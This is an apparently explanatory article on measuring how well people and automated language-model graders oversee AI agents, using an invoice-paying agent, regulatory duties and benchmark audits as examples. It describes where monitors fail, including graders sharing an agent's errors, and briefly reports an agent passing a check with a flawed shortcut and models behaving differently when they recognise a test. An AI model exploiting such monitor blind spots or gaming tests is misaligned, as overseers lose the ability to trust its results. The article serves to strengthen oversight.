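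An audit that checks only results can miss a faulty method. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

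The invoice agent that compares only supplier names has the same kind of fault. It pays correctly as long as no account number changes, so an auditor who checked only outcomes might count thousands of correct payments before the first fraud. Auditors need the trace, and should be able to record "right result, wrong method" as a finding.

Someone watching live has no time to read a trace and needs a few cues that make errors easy to see. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. The equivalent for invoices is to show the two account numbers side by side instead of the words "account verified".

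Even a good cue can miss errors. In the same task, an agent that carelessly moved data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one could shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. The lab also didn't watch its agents continuously, so although the plot was a useful cue, it wasn't tested in live monitoring.

The team debated how much of the method to give the agent in the prompt. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more because it used more tokens, the units of text by which vendors usually charge. The team also worried that a very detailed prompt would give away the solution.

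That worry applies to a test of an agent's ability. The invoice company wants correct payments, so it has no reason to withhold the instruction to compare account numbers digit by digit. To write such instructions, the manager needs past errors grouped by type and prompt version, along with the permissions the agent had when each error occurred.

### Who may see a reviewer's figures

The record contains personal data about suppliers, some of whom are individuals with private bank accounts. It also tracks each reviewer's working day minute by minute. Rao and colleagues list privacy among the barriers to monitoring. They mainly have an AI system's users in mind, but the same concern applies to reviewers.

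There is a good case for looking at individual reviewers. The GitHub study by Yu and colleagues showed that people on the same task can change in opposite directions. A company that looks only at the team average might miss these changes, or fail to notice that one person needs a break or more training.

The case against using such figures for discipline seems stronger. They rest on few errors. If a reviewer has caught 8 of 20 known errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 22% to 61%. Reviewers also handle different payments, and those who expect punishment may reject more or leave pages open for longer without reading any better. Passi and Singh warn that people who oversee agents can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. R3, who approved a payment that the screen described as verified, would be a good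 example.

One reasonable arrangement lets reviewers see their own figures and managers see team figures. One or two people who are responsible for review quality, but don't decide on pay or dismissal, could see individual figures and use them to offer help. The company should put these rules in writing, including an exception for suspected fraud by a reviewer, before it collects the data.

Replacing names with codes such as R3 doesn't always hide who people are. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can identify a person even when the identifier reveals nothing. In a team of three, for example, anyone with the shift rota can work out from the timestamps who R3 is.

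### What the law and the regulators ask for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's report requires a company to measure a catch rate. Summaries by lawyers and consultants of Singapore's framework for agents in finance don't mention such a requirement either.

The AI Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, but the Act lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. If the invoice company used an automated grader to score its reviewers, those duties might apply to the grader even if they don't apply to the agent.

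As adopted in 2024, the Act divides the relevant duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically log relevant events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Mainly provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
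| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale, to check that the system still complies |

Article 12 doesn't list required fields for most systems, so a system could comply without recording what the reviewer saw or how the decision turned out. Logs kept for only the six-month minimum in Article 26 would cover the fraud in the example but wouldn't go back far enough for a comparison with the year before.

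Article 14 comes closest to addressing complacency. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, and remain aware of possible automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce.

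Another weakness is that awareness of the bias may not change much, given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings on training. A reviewer could describe the bias perfectly and still catch only 40% of errors. Under Article 72, providers have to show continued compliance, which arguably includes showing that people can still oversee the system. A measured catch rate would be good evidence of that, but Article 72 doesn't require one and the Act sets no minimum.

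None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the AI Act, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. Article 72 is in a different chapter from the other three, but it concerns the same high-risk systems and should have little practical effect before the new dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

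The Omnibus also softened a duty that does apply to the invoice company. Article 4 used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". It now requires them to take measures to support its development. A training course for reviewers would presumably count, regardless of its effect on their catch rate.

NIST's report surveys problems and imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues drew on workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. They suggest that research may be neglecting "human factors", because these made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. But the gaps they list under that heading mostly concern users' behaviour, intentions and feedback, and don't include a reviewer's catch rate.

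The framework closest to the invoice example is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published with banks and technology companies in July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers agents that act on their own, including those that initiate payments. SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Charltons Quantum's commentary *Singapore* (2026) describes the checkpoint as equivalent to a second person's approval, with the rules written in code. The system records the proposal, validation, decision and execution.

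Fatigue and complacency don't affect such a checkpoint, but it catches only what its rules cover. Payment 48213 would pass if the rules tested the amount and the supplier's name but not the account number. The four items that Charltons Quantum lists also cover nothing after execution, so they wouldn't by themselves show that the money went to a fraudster.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum still expects inspectors to ask about SAFR eventually, because the regulator's earlier AI frameworks also began as voluntary guidance and now shape its conversations with firms. That is plausible, but inspectors may ask for the checkpoint and its audit trail without asking how many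 errors the checkpoint misses.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues for going further in a letter to The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He says banks should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls, and the industry needs evidence on where intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. He also says that no single formula can determine whether a checkpoint works. A catch rate alone can't do so, because it doesn't account for delay or the size of each loss, but without one a bank would struggle to show that its reviewers stop many errors.

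## Testing the agent repeatedly and checking its graders

A supplier may take five weeks to report a missing payment. If the invoice company tests the agent itself, it can learn sooner that the agent has got worse. It can run the agent on a fixed set of test invoices, add new ones from recent work, and have an automated grader, usually a language model, score the traces of live payments.

### Fixed tests, fresh tasks and live grading

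A fixed test suite might contain 200 past invoices, each with a known correct decision, in a copy of the payment system that can't move money. The company would run the suite before every change to the model, prompt or tools, and once a week even if it has changed nothing. The weekly run matters because suppliers redesign their invoices and vendors may change the service without changing the model's name. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing at regular intervals because an agent that passed last year may fail once data formats and tools have changed.

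Ordinary invoices make a poor suite because the agent rarely fails them. At an error rate of 1%, it would fail about two of 200, and if the rate doubled it would fail about four, a difference that could easily be luck. The company would need roughly 2,300 ordinary invoices per run to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. The suite should therefore consist mostly of hard cases, such as changed bank details, near-duplicate invoices and partial deliveries. If the agent fails 20% of those, even 200 items give a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%. However, the failure rate on hard cases is not an estimate of the error rate on real payments.

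A fixed suite also becomes outdated, so the company might add 20 recent payments a month, after a person has re-checked each one to establish the right decision. These should include newly discovered escaped errors, and also some payments chosen at random so that the suite isn't limited to the kinds of failure somebody has already noticed.

Live grading covers all 2,000 payments a week, including kinds nobody thought to put in the suite. But it relies on a grader's judgment instead of known answers, and the grader makes mistakes too.

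### Success, consistency, robustness and severity

The simplest measure is average success, the share of test runs in which the agent does the task correctly. Two agents can both average 80% and still behave very differently. Agent A might always handle the same 160 of the 200 test invoices correctly and always fail the other 40, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on every invoice.

Consistency over repeated runs separates them. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate

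outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at that task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. Agent A is much easier to oversee, because the company can find out what the 40 invoices have in common and send similar ones to a person. With agent B, nobody can tell in advance which payment will go wrong, and a single run of the suite is a poor guide to the next. (Few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.49 on average, so the company should compare only scores based on the same number of runs.)

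Robustness is how well performance holds up under small changes that shouldn't matter. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed details such as field names and date formats, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. Their robustness score is the success rate under these conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. For an agent that is nearly always right, this score can stay close to 1 even when errors become several times more common. If success falls from 99% to 96% when dates appear in American format, robustness is still 0.97 but the error rate has quadrupled, so the invoice company should compare error rates instead.

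To measure severity, they have a language model look for broken rules and weight each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity. They keep it out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a small share of catastrophic failures. Multiplying frequency by severity has a similar weakness. An agent with minor violations in 2% of tasks gets the same score as one with severe violations in 0.5%, but a finance department would probably not consider them equally bad. The company could record the money at risk in each failure and have someone read every severe case.

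Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. Overall reliability improved only a little over the 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but many were still sensitive to reworded instructions. Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

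That finding is relevant to an agent that pays invoices, but 26 tasks is a small sample, and the researchers used only one software setup for each set of tasks. They also measured how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. That separation had generally improved on the customer service tasks, but not noticeably on the general ones. A company that wants its reviewer to concentrate on payments the agent is unsure about should first test how well the agent's confidence predicts its errors on the company's own invoices.

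### Two declines that Anthropic's tests missed

Even a provider with far more testing capacity than an invoice company can miss a decline that its users notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, and Anthropic began investigating late that month. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a compiler fault, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token.

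Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test of the final result can miss it. Anthropic tested regularly but not continuously on the production systems, where the routing went wrong. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

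Averages probably also hid some of the damage. At 0.8%, the routing bug would affect about four of 500 test requests sent through the live system. But users whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again, so a few people had a much worse experience than average. Similarly, a fault that affects one supplier's invoices would barely change the overall score, so the company should also look at results by supplier and invoice type.

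Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, to three changes in the products around the model:

| Change | Why testing did not prevent the problem |
|---|---|
| 4 March: lower default reasoning effort | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits; Anthropic accepted the trade-off, but users disliked it |
| 26 March: a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
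| 16 April: an instruction to write less | Several weeks of tests showed no decline; a broader suite later showed a 3% drop |

The bug of 26 March got past human and automated code review, several types of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. InfoQ (2026) attributes the failure partly to staff using different builds from the public and to a test suite too narrow to detect the 3% drop. InfoQ also mentions Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. A customer that keeps its traces can check for a decline itself instead of waiting for the vendor.

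More varied tests might still miss a drop of that size if there are too few of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, a company needs about 2,900 independent test runs of each version. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces this number, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing in production. The 2026 problems were of a different kind, so they show how much a test suite can leave out rather than that those measures failed. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version, run a broad suite for every change to Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions), and introduce risky changes gradually. The invoice company could do the same on a small scale by testing the exact setup that handles real payments, including tasks the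 agent starts on Friday and resumes on Monday, and by sending a tenth of payments through a new version before the rest.

### How test suites decay

A test suite that worked well in its first year can become uninformative because the agent passes nearly everything (saturation), the answers get into the model's training or instructions (leakage), or the answer key is wrong. Two audits by OpenAI found all three problems in well-known programming tests.

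SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 to remove unfair problems from an older set, and three experts reviewed each problem. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a specific function name that was not in the problem description, while others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

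OpenAI had picked problems its model found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the flawed problems, of which there were about 82, make up 16% of all 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so a large part of the gap between 80.9% and a perfect score came from the tests.

The problems had also leaked. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro.

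OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In an audit using AI agents, a researcher made the final judgement and counted 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while a separate team of engineers counted 34.1%. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. This is possible because, while some broken tasks have overly strict tests that reject correct work, others have tests that check too little and accept incomplete work.

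The invoice company's test suite can have the same problems. An engineer may paste a failed test invoice into the prompt as an example, and the agent then passes that item without getting better at similar ones. A supplier may change banks, which makes the account number in the answer key wrong. Saturation is less serious here than when comparing models, because a score of 100% can still fall after a bad update. But a suite of only easy items would miss small declines.

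| What has happened to a test item | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent has passed it in every run across several versions | Move it to a small set of easy checks that run with every change |
| Its answer has appeared in the prompt, training data or the agent's memory | Retire it |
| A supplier's details or a company rule has changed | Correct the answer or retire the item |
| Two experts disagree about the right decision | Settle the question or remove the item |
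| The agent fails it for the first time | Check the answer key before counting the failure |

The company should also check the answers for a sample of passed items. If it investigates only failures, it will miss the mistakes that make the agent look good. It should hide perhaps 50 items from anyone who writes prompts. When it replaces items, it should run the same version of the agent on the old and new suites, because a lower score on the new suite may only mean that the new items are harder. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good score doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on real payments.

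### How well language models grade traces

Live grading avoids some of these problems because the work is real and always new. Its value depends on what the grader sees. Some graders read only the user's request and the agent's final reply, which takes little effort but doesn't show them how the agent did the work.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested graders on a simulated customer support desk. A scripted agent handled requests correctly, and the experimenter then put a single fault into each of many copies of these runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. For each of four fault types that left the reply unchanged, a grader that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the correct originals just as often, because its input was the same for both, so it could not detect these faults.

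When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trace and told it to check every step, it flagged all the faults of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. Each faulty reply contained one of four invented promises, and the grader caught one of these promises every time but the other three in only one of 42 cases. The models in this study were small and the faults artificial, so a larger grader may do better. The method is still useful for the invoice company, which can change one detail in each of several correct traces and see whether its grader flags the altered copies more often than the originals.

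Longer traces are harder to grade. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people write pairs of similar instructions for desktop computer tasks and record themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair produces a trace that looks competent and complete but does the wrong thing. The typical item had 121 steps. In one, the user had asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon. Everything after that went normally.

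GPT-5.5, equipped with tools for searching the trace, was the best of eleven models. On the harder part of the benchmark, it recognised 90.0% of the failures and accepted 71.8% of the successes. Claude Opus 4.7, also with tools, recognised 75.4% and accepted 76.7%. GPT-5.5's average of the two rates was 80.9% with tools and 68.6% when it received the whole trace at once, but one version of the open model Qwen averaged 70.4% with tools and 77.6% without them.

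These figures are probably too pessimistic for invoices. The harder part contains items that three other models often judged wrongly, and GPT-5.5 averaged 92.6% on the easier part. An invoice trace also has perhaps five steps rather than 121, so a trace from an agent that closes the company's books each month would be a closer match. A grader can still misjudge a short trace. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes "argument blindness", in which a grader fails to notice that an agent passed a wrong value to a tool. For the invoice company, that value could be a bank account number.

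### Correcting the flagged rate

To interpret a grader's output, the company needs payments that people have labelled as right or wrong, for example during re-checks. It can then calculate the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong payments it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of correct payments it does not flag. Sensitivity corresponds to a reviewer's catch rate, and specificity corresponds to 1 minus the reviewer's false rejection rate.

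Testing a grader means measuring both the share of faulty runs it flags and the share of correct runs it passes. One small grader in Mohammadi's experiment flagged 99% of faulty runs, but also every correct run. Overall agreement with people can also be misleading. If 1% of payments are wrong, a grader that approves everything agrees with people 99% of the time. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports that a language model and a rule-based check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

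The flagged rate is generally different from the error rate, because the grader misses some wrong payments and flags some correct ones:

flagged rate = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the error rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 3% of the invoice agent's payments. The estimated share of wrong payments is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.68, or about 1.5%. Of 2,000 payments, about 29 are wrong, and the grader flags about 21 of these, along with about 39 correct payments that someone then has to check.

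If specificity is 97%, the estimated error rate is zero, because a grader that wrongly flags 3% of correct payments would produce all 60 flags even if the agent never made a mistake. At 96%, the formula gives a negative error rate, a sign that the calibration no longer fits or that chance has distorted the figures.

A one-percentage-point difference in specificity can therefore determine whether the agent appears to have a problem, and a small set of labels can't measure specificity that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used this correction with a specificity of 96.8%, based on 91 of 94 labelled cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%. That much uncertainty may be acceptable when the thing being counted is common, but not when it occurs in 1% of payments.

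Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. In simplified form, with n graded payments, m₁ labelled wrong payments and m₀ labelled correct ones, the variance is

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate, r the corrected error rate, Se sensitivity and Sp specificity. When errors are rare, r² is tiny, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters and extra labels should go mostly to correct payments. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten payments of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

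In the invoice example, one week of grading, with 500 payments labelled correct and 100 labelled wrong, gives an estimated error level of 1.5%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. If people instead labelled 500 randomly chosen payments and ignored the grader, the margin would be about 1 point. So a mediocre grader is a poor way to estimate the *level* of rare errors.

The grader is much better at detecting a change in the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, it would flag about 54 payments a week. If a bad update raised the rate to 5%, it would flag about 108, far outside normal weekly variation. The company would notice within a week, without waiting for suppliers to complain, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same.

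### When the agent or the grader changes

An update to the agent can break that condition, because a new model may make subtler errors or write more convincing explanations, and either could lower the grader's sensitivity. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used exam questions to test whether a grader's calibration carries over from one model to another. The measure was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. In mathematics, the Gemma 4 grader scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on another's, but in biology it scored 0.18 and 0.53. Another grader, Mistral Large, had a similar gap in biology, so the problem is probably not specific to Gemma 4.

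The correction divides by this measure, so a weak grader magnifies any mismatch. In one of the two subjects, correcting both models' results with the same calibration made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. A company comparing its agent before and after an update could easily make this mistake, because it would naturally reuse the old calibration. Grader errors affect such comparisons even without a correction. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), based on 931 traces from phone-operating agents, reports that misjudging 10–15% of traces can substantially change the ranking of agents.

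The company should therefore have people label a new sample after each major change to the agent. Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ worked better when the grader was weak. It starts with the error rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the share of all payments the grader flags and the share it flags in that sample. PPI++ needs new labels for each model but relies less on the grader.

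A change in the grader can look like a change in the agent. If an update raised the grader's specificity from 98% to 99%, the flagged rate in the example would fall from 3% to about 2%, even though the agent made as many errors as before. The company should keep the grader on one version where it can, and test any new version on the same labelled payments before switching. It should also run both versions on live traces for a few weeks to see how the old and new figures relate.

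The software that runs the grader can also affect how often it flags faults. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with the same prompt on a newer version of that software, the share of unchanged-reply faults flagged fell to between 20% and 26%. The grader still detected nothing, but anyone who watched only the flagged rate would have seen a large drop. The record for each payment should therefore include the grader's model, prompt and serving software.

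### Errors that graders and agents share

A grader is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If both treat a matching supplier name as proof that an invoice is genuine, the grader will miss the same fake invoices as the agent. Its overall sensitivity could still be 70% because it catches duplicates and wrong amounts. The company should therefore calculate sensitivity separately for each important type of error, although this requires more labelled errors.

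Using another developer's model as the grader may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different providers were about as correlated as graders from the same one. The first and last studies differ on whether sharing a developer matters, but both may be right, because the first used multiple-choice questions and the last used judgements about which of two answers is better. Choosing a different developer is still an easy precaution, but the company shouldn't assume that it makes the grader independent.

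Adding more graders has a similar limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent graders a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

where k is the number of graders and c the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent graders would almost never all have failed together. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is weaker evidence than it looks, and the items on which everyone agrees are also the ones that a company is least likely to send to a person.

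For errors that can be defined exactly, such as a mismatch between two account numbers, an ordinary program is a better check than another language model. For other errors, people who haven't seen the grader's verdict have to supply the labels. If the company labelled only the payments its grader flagged, it would learn how many flags were false but nothing about the errors the grader missed.

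## What the review log can and cannot show

Test suites and graders measure the agent. The easiest way to learn about the reviewer is from the review log, which already contains every decision and the time it took. But the log doesn't record which payments were wrong. If the invoice reviewer approved 1,988 of 2,000 payments last week, a manager can't tell from the log whether 2 of those approvals were mistakes or 32.

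Mitchell and colleagues list several signals of weakening review in an inventory of ways to support people who oversee agents. The table combines these with edits and stated confidence, two other signals that a company could log.

| Signal | What weaker checking might look like | Innocent change that looks the same | Basis in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Falls while the agent errs as often as before | The agent makes fewer errors | Research on clinical alerts |
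| Review time | Falls while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer gains experience, or the screen gets clearer | Research on AI-assisted decisions |
| Review time against complexity | Complicated payments take no longer than simple ones | The screen summarises complicated payments well | Research on AI-assisted decisions |
| Requests for more evidence | The reviewer stops asking, even about large payments | The screen already shows the evidence | New proposal, no validation |
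| Edits before approval | The reviewer stops correcting small mistakes | The agent makes fewer small mistakes | Not in the inventory |
| Stated confidence | The reviewer reports high confidence in every decision | Payments have become easier to judge | Not in the inventory |

The research that Mitchell and colleagues cite for rejection rates and review times isn't about reviewing agents' actions, so it may not apply here. They also propose comparing the agent's writing style with signs of fatigue in the reviewer, in case its summaries become more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires. This idea is new and hasn't been validated either. Such a pattern could also have an innocent explanation. At the end of a quarter, the reviewer may be tired because there are many payments, and the summaries may be short because most of those payments are routine.

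### One rejection rate, several explanations

The rejection rate is the share of all proposed payments that the reviewer rejects, rightly or wrongly:

rejection rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false rejection rate

At first, the invoice reviewer rejected 4.95% of payments, or 99 a week. A year later, the rate was 0.6%, or 12 a week. Most of that fall would have happened even if the reviewer had not changed, because the agent's error rate had dropped to 1%. At that error rate, a reviewer with the original catch rate of 80% and false rejection rate of 1% would have rejected about 36 payments a week.

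A rejection rate of 0.6% also fits very different situations. The false rejection rate is 0.2% in every row of this table:

| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors caught per week | Correct payments rejected | All rejections | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 8 | about 4 | about 12 | 2 |
| 1% | 40% | 8 | about 4 | about 12 | 12 |
| 2% | 20% | 8 | about 4 | about 12 | 32 |

The manager who sees 12 rejections may have an excellent agent and a careful reviewer, or a worse agent and a reviewer who has nearly stopped checking. Investigating the rejections doesn't help, because 8 are justified and 4 are mistaken in both cases. The manager needs to know how many errors are among the *approved* payments. If the company plants known errors, it can assess the reviewer without that number, because it knows how many of the planted errors the reviewer should have caught.

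Complaints also narrow the range of possible catch rates, but slowly. If the reviewer caught 8 errors in one week and suppliers report another 8 from that week over the next three months, the reviewer faced at least 16 errors and caught at most half of them. That rules out a catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be below 50% because other errors may never come to light.

The rejection rate is better at revealing a change in the agent. After the bad update in the example, the error rate returns to 5%. The reviewer still catches only 40% of errors but now rejects about 44 payments a week instead of 12, an increase large enough to notice without statistics.

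A decline in the reviewer's performance is much harder to see. If the catch rate halved again, from 40% to 20%, and the agent stayed the same, rejections would fall from 12 a week to 8. Counts this small vary by three or four a week by chance. The company would need roughly ten weeks of data from before the decline and ten from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Yu and colleagues, who studied reviews of coding agents on GitHub, recommend "streak audits", in which someone inspects the work of a reviewer who has approved many proposals in a row. How long a streak must be to raise suspicion depends on the agent's error rate. If the agent made errors in 5% of payments, a perfect invoice reviewer would approve 200 in a row about once in five years. If the rate fell to 1%, the same reviewer would do so two or three times a week. A company that kept its original threshold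 would therefore get more false alarms as its agent improved.

The rejection rate also changes when the mix of payments sent to the reviewer changes. If the company introduces a program that blocks mismatched account numbers before review, the reviewer sees fewer obvious errors and the rejection rate falls. The same problem arises with coding agents. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. These users see different prompts from everyone else, so comparing the two groups' rejection rates would be a poor way to tell who checks more carefully.

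### Review time and complexity

Reviewer R3 spent 12 seconds on payment 48213, which was fraudulent. Whether that was too short depends on what R3 had to do. If it takes at least ten seconds to open a supplier's file and read the account number, a reviewer who approves a payment after four seconds almost certainly hasn't checked the number. A long review is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did check it, because they may have been on the phone.

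The clock also has to start when the reviewer opens the payment. Otherwise the measured time includes time in the queue, as it did for the GitHub reviewers.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared log signals with how students responded to planted errors. They gave 55 students on an introductory programming course a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. The researchers planted some suggestions that contradicted what the student was trying to do, such as counting down in a program that needed to count up. Students who waited longer before acting on suggestions accepted fewer of the planted ones, but the correlation was only −0.26, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a group this small. The researchers point out that experienced students can also respond quickly because they recognise a bad suggestion at a glance.

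The share of suggestions that students accepted with the Tab key correlated much more strongly with failed checks (0.73), partly because accepting a planted suggestion counted as failing, so a student who accepted everything was bound to fail. A student could also have passed without reading any suggestions, by ignoring them all. Running the code often, usually a good habit, also correlated with more failed checks. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement.

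Comparing review time with invoice complexity helps distinguish experience from inattention. An experienced reviewer should still take longer over a 40-line invoice with partial deliveries than over the monthly phone bill. If both take 12 seconds, the reviewer may not be checking either one. The comparison also works without old records, since a single week's reviews are enough.

The weakness of comparing review time with invoice complexity is how complexity is measured. A company can easily count an invoice's lines, but payment 48213 was dangerous because of a changed account number, and an invoice like that might have only one line. A reviewer who sensibly spends more time on long invoices could still rush through the riskiest payments.

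### Evidence, edits and comments

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. They suggest tracking whether people ask for more information as the stakes rise. The invoice company could record whether the reviewer opens the link to the account on file, and whether they do so more often for large payments or new suppliers.

Link clicks seem to be the most promising of the untested signals, because they relate to a specific check. If R3 didn't open the link and had no other source for the account number, R3 can't have compared the two numbers. But a click shows only that the reviewer opened the page, and a redesign that puts both numbers on the main screen would cut the clicks to zero while making the check easier.

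Edit rates are hard to interpret for the same reason as rejection rates. They depend on both how many payments need correcting and how many of those the reviewer notices. An edit is still useful evidence, since a reviewer who corrects the due date must have looked at it, but it doesn't show whether they checked the account number.

Where reviewers can edit a suggestion after accepting it, the log also has to link the edit to the acceptance. In the study by Hutchison and colleagues, students accepted an average of 17 suggestions with Tab and left them unchanged, but they edited nearly 18 others immediately after accepting them. A log that counted only the first keypress would have shown about twice as many acceptances as the students left unchanged.

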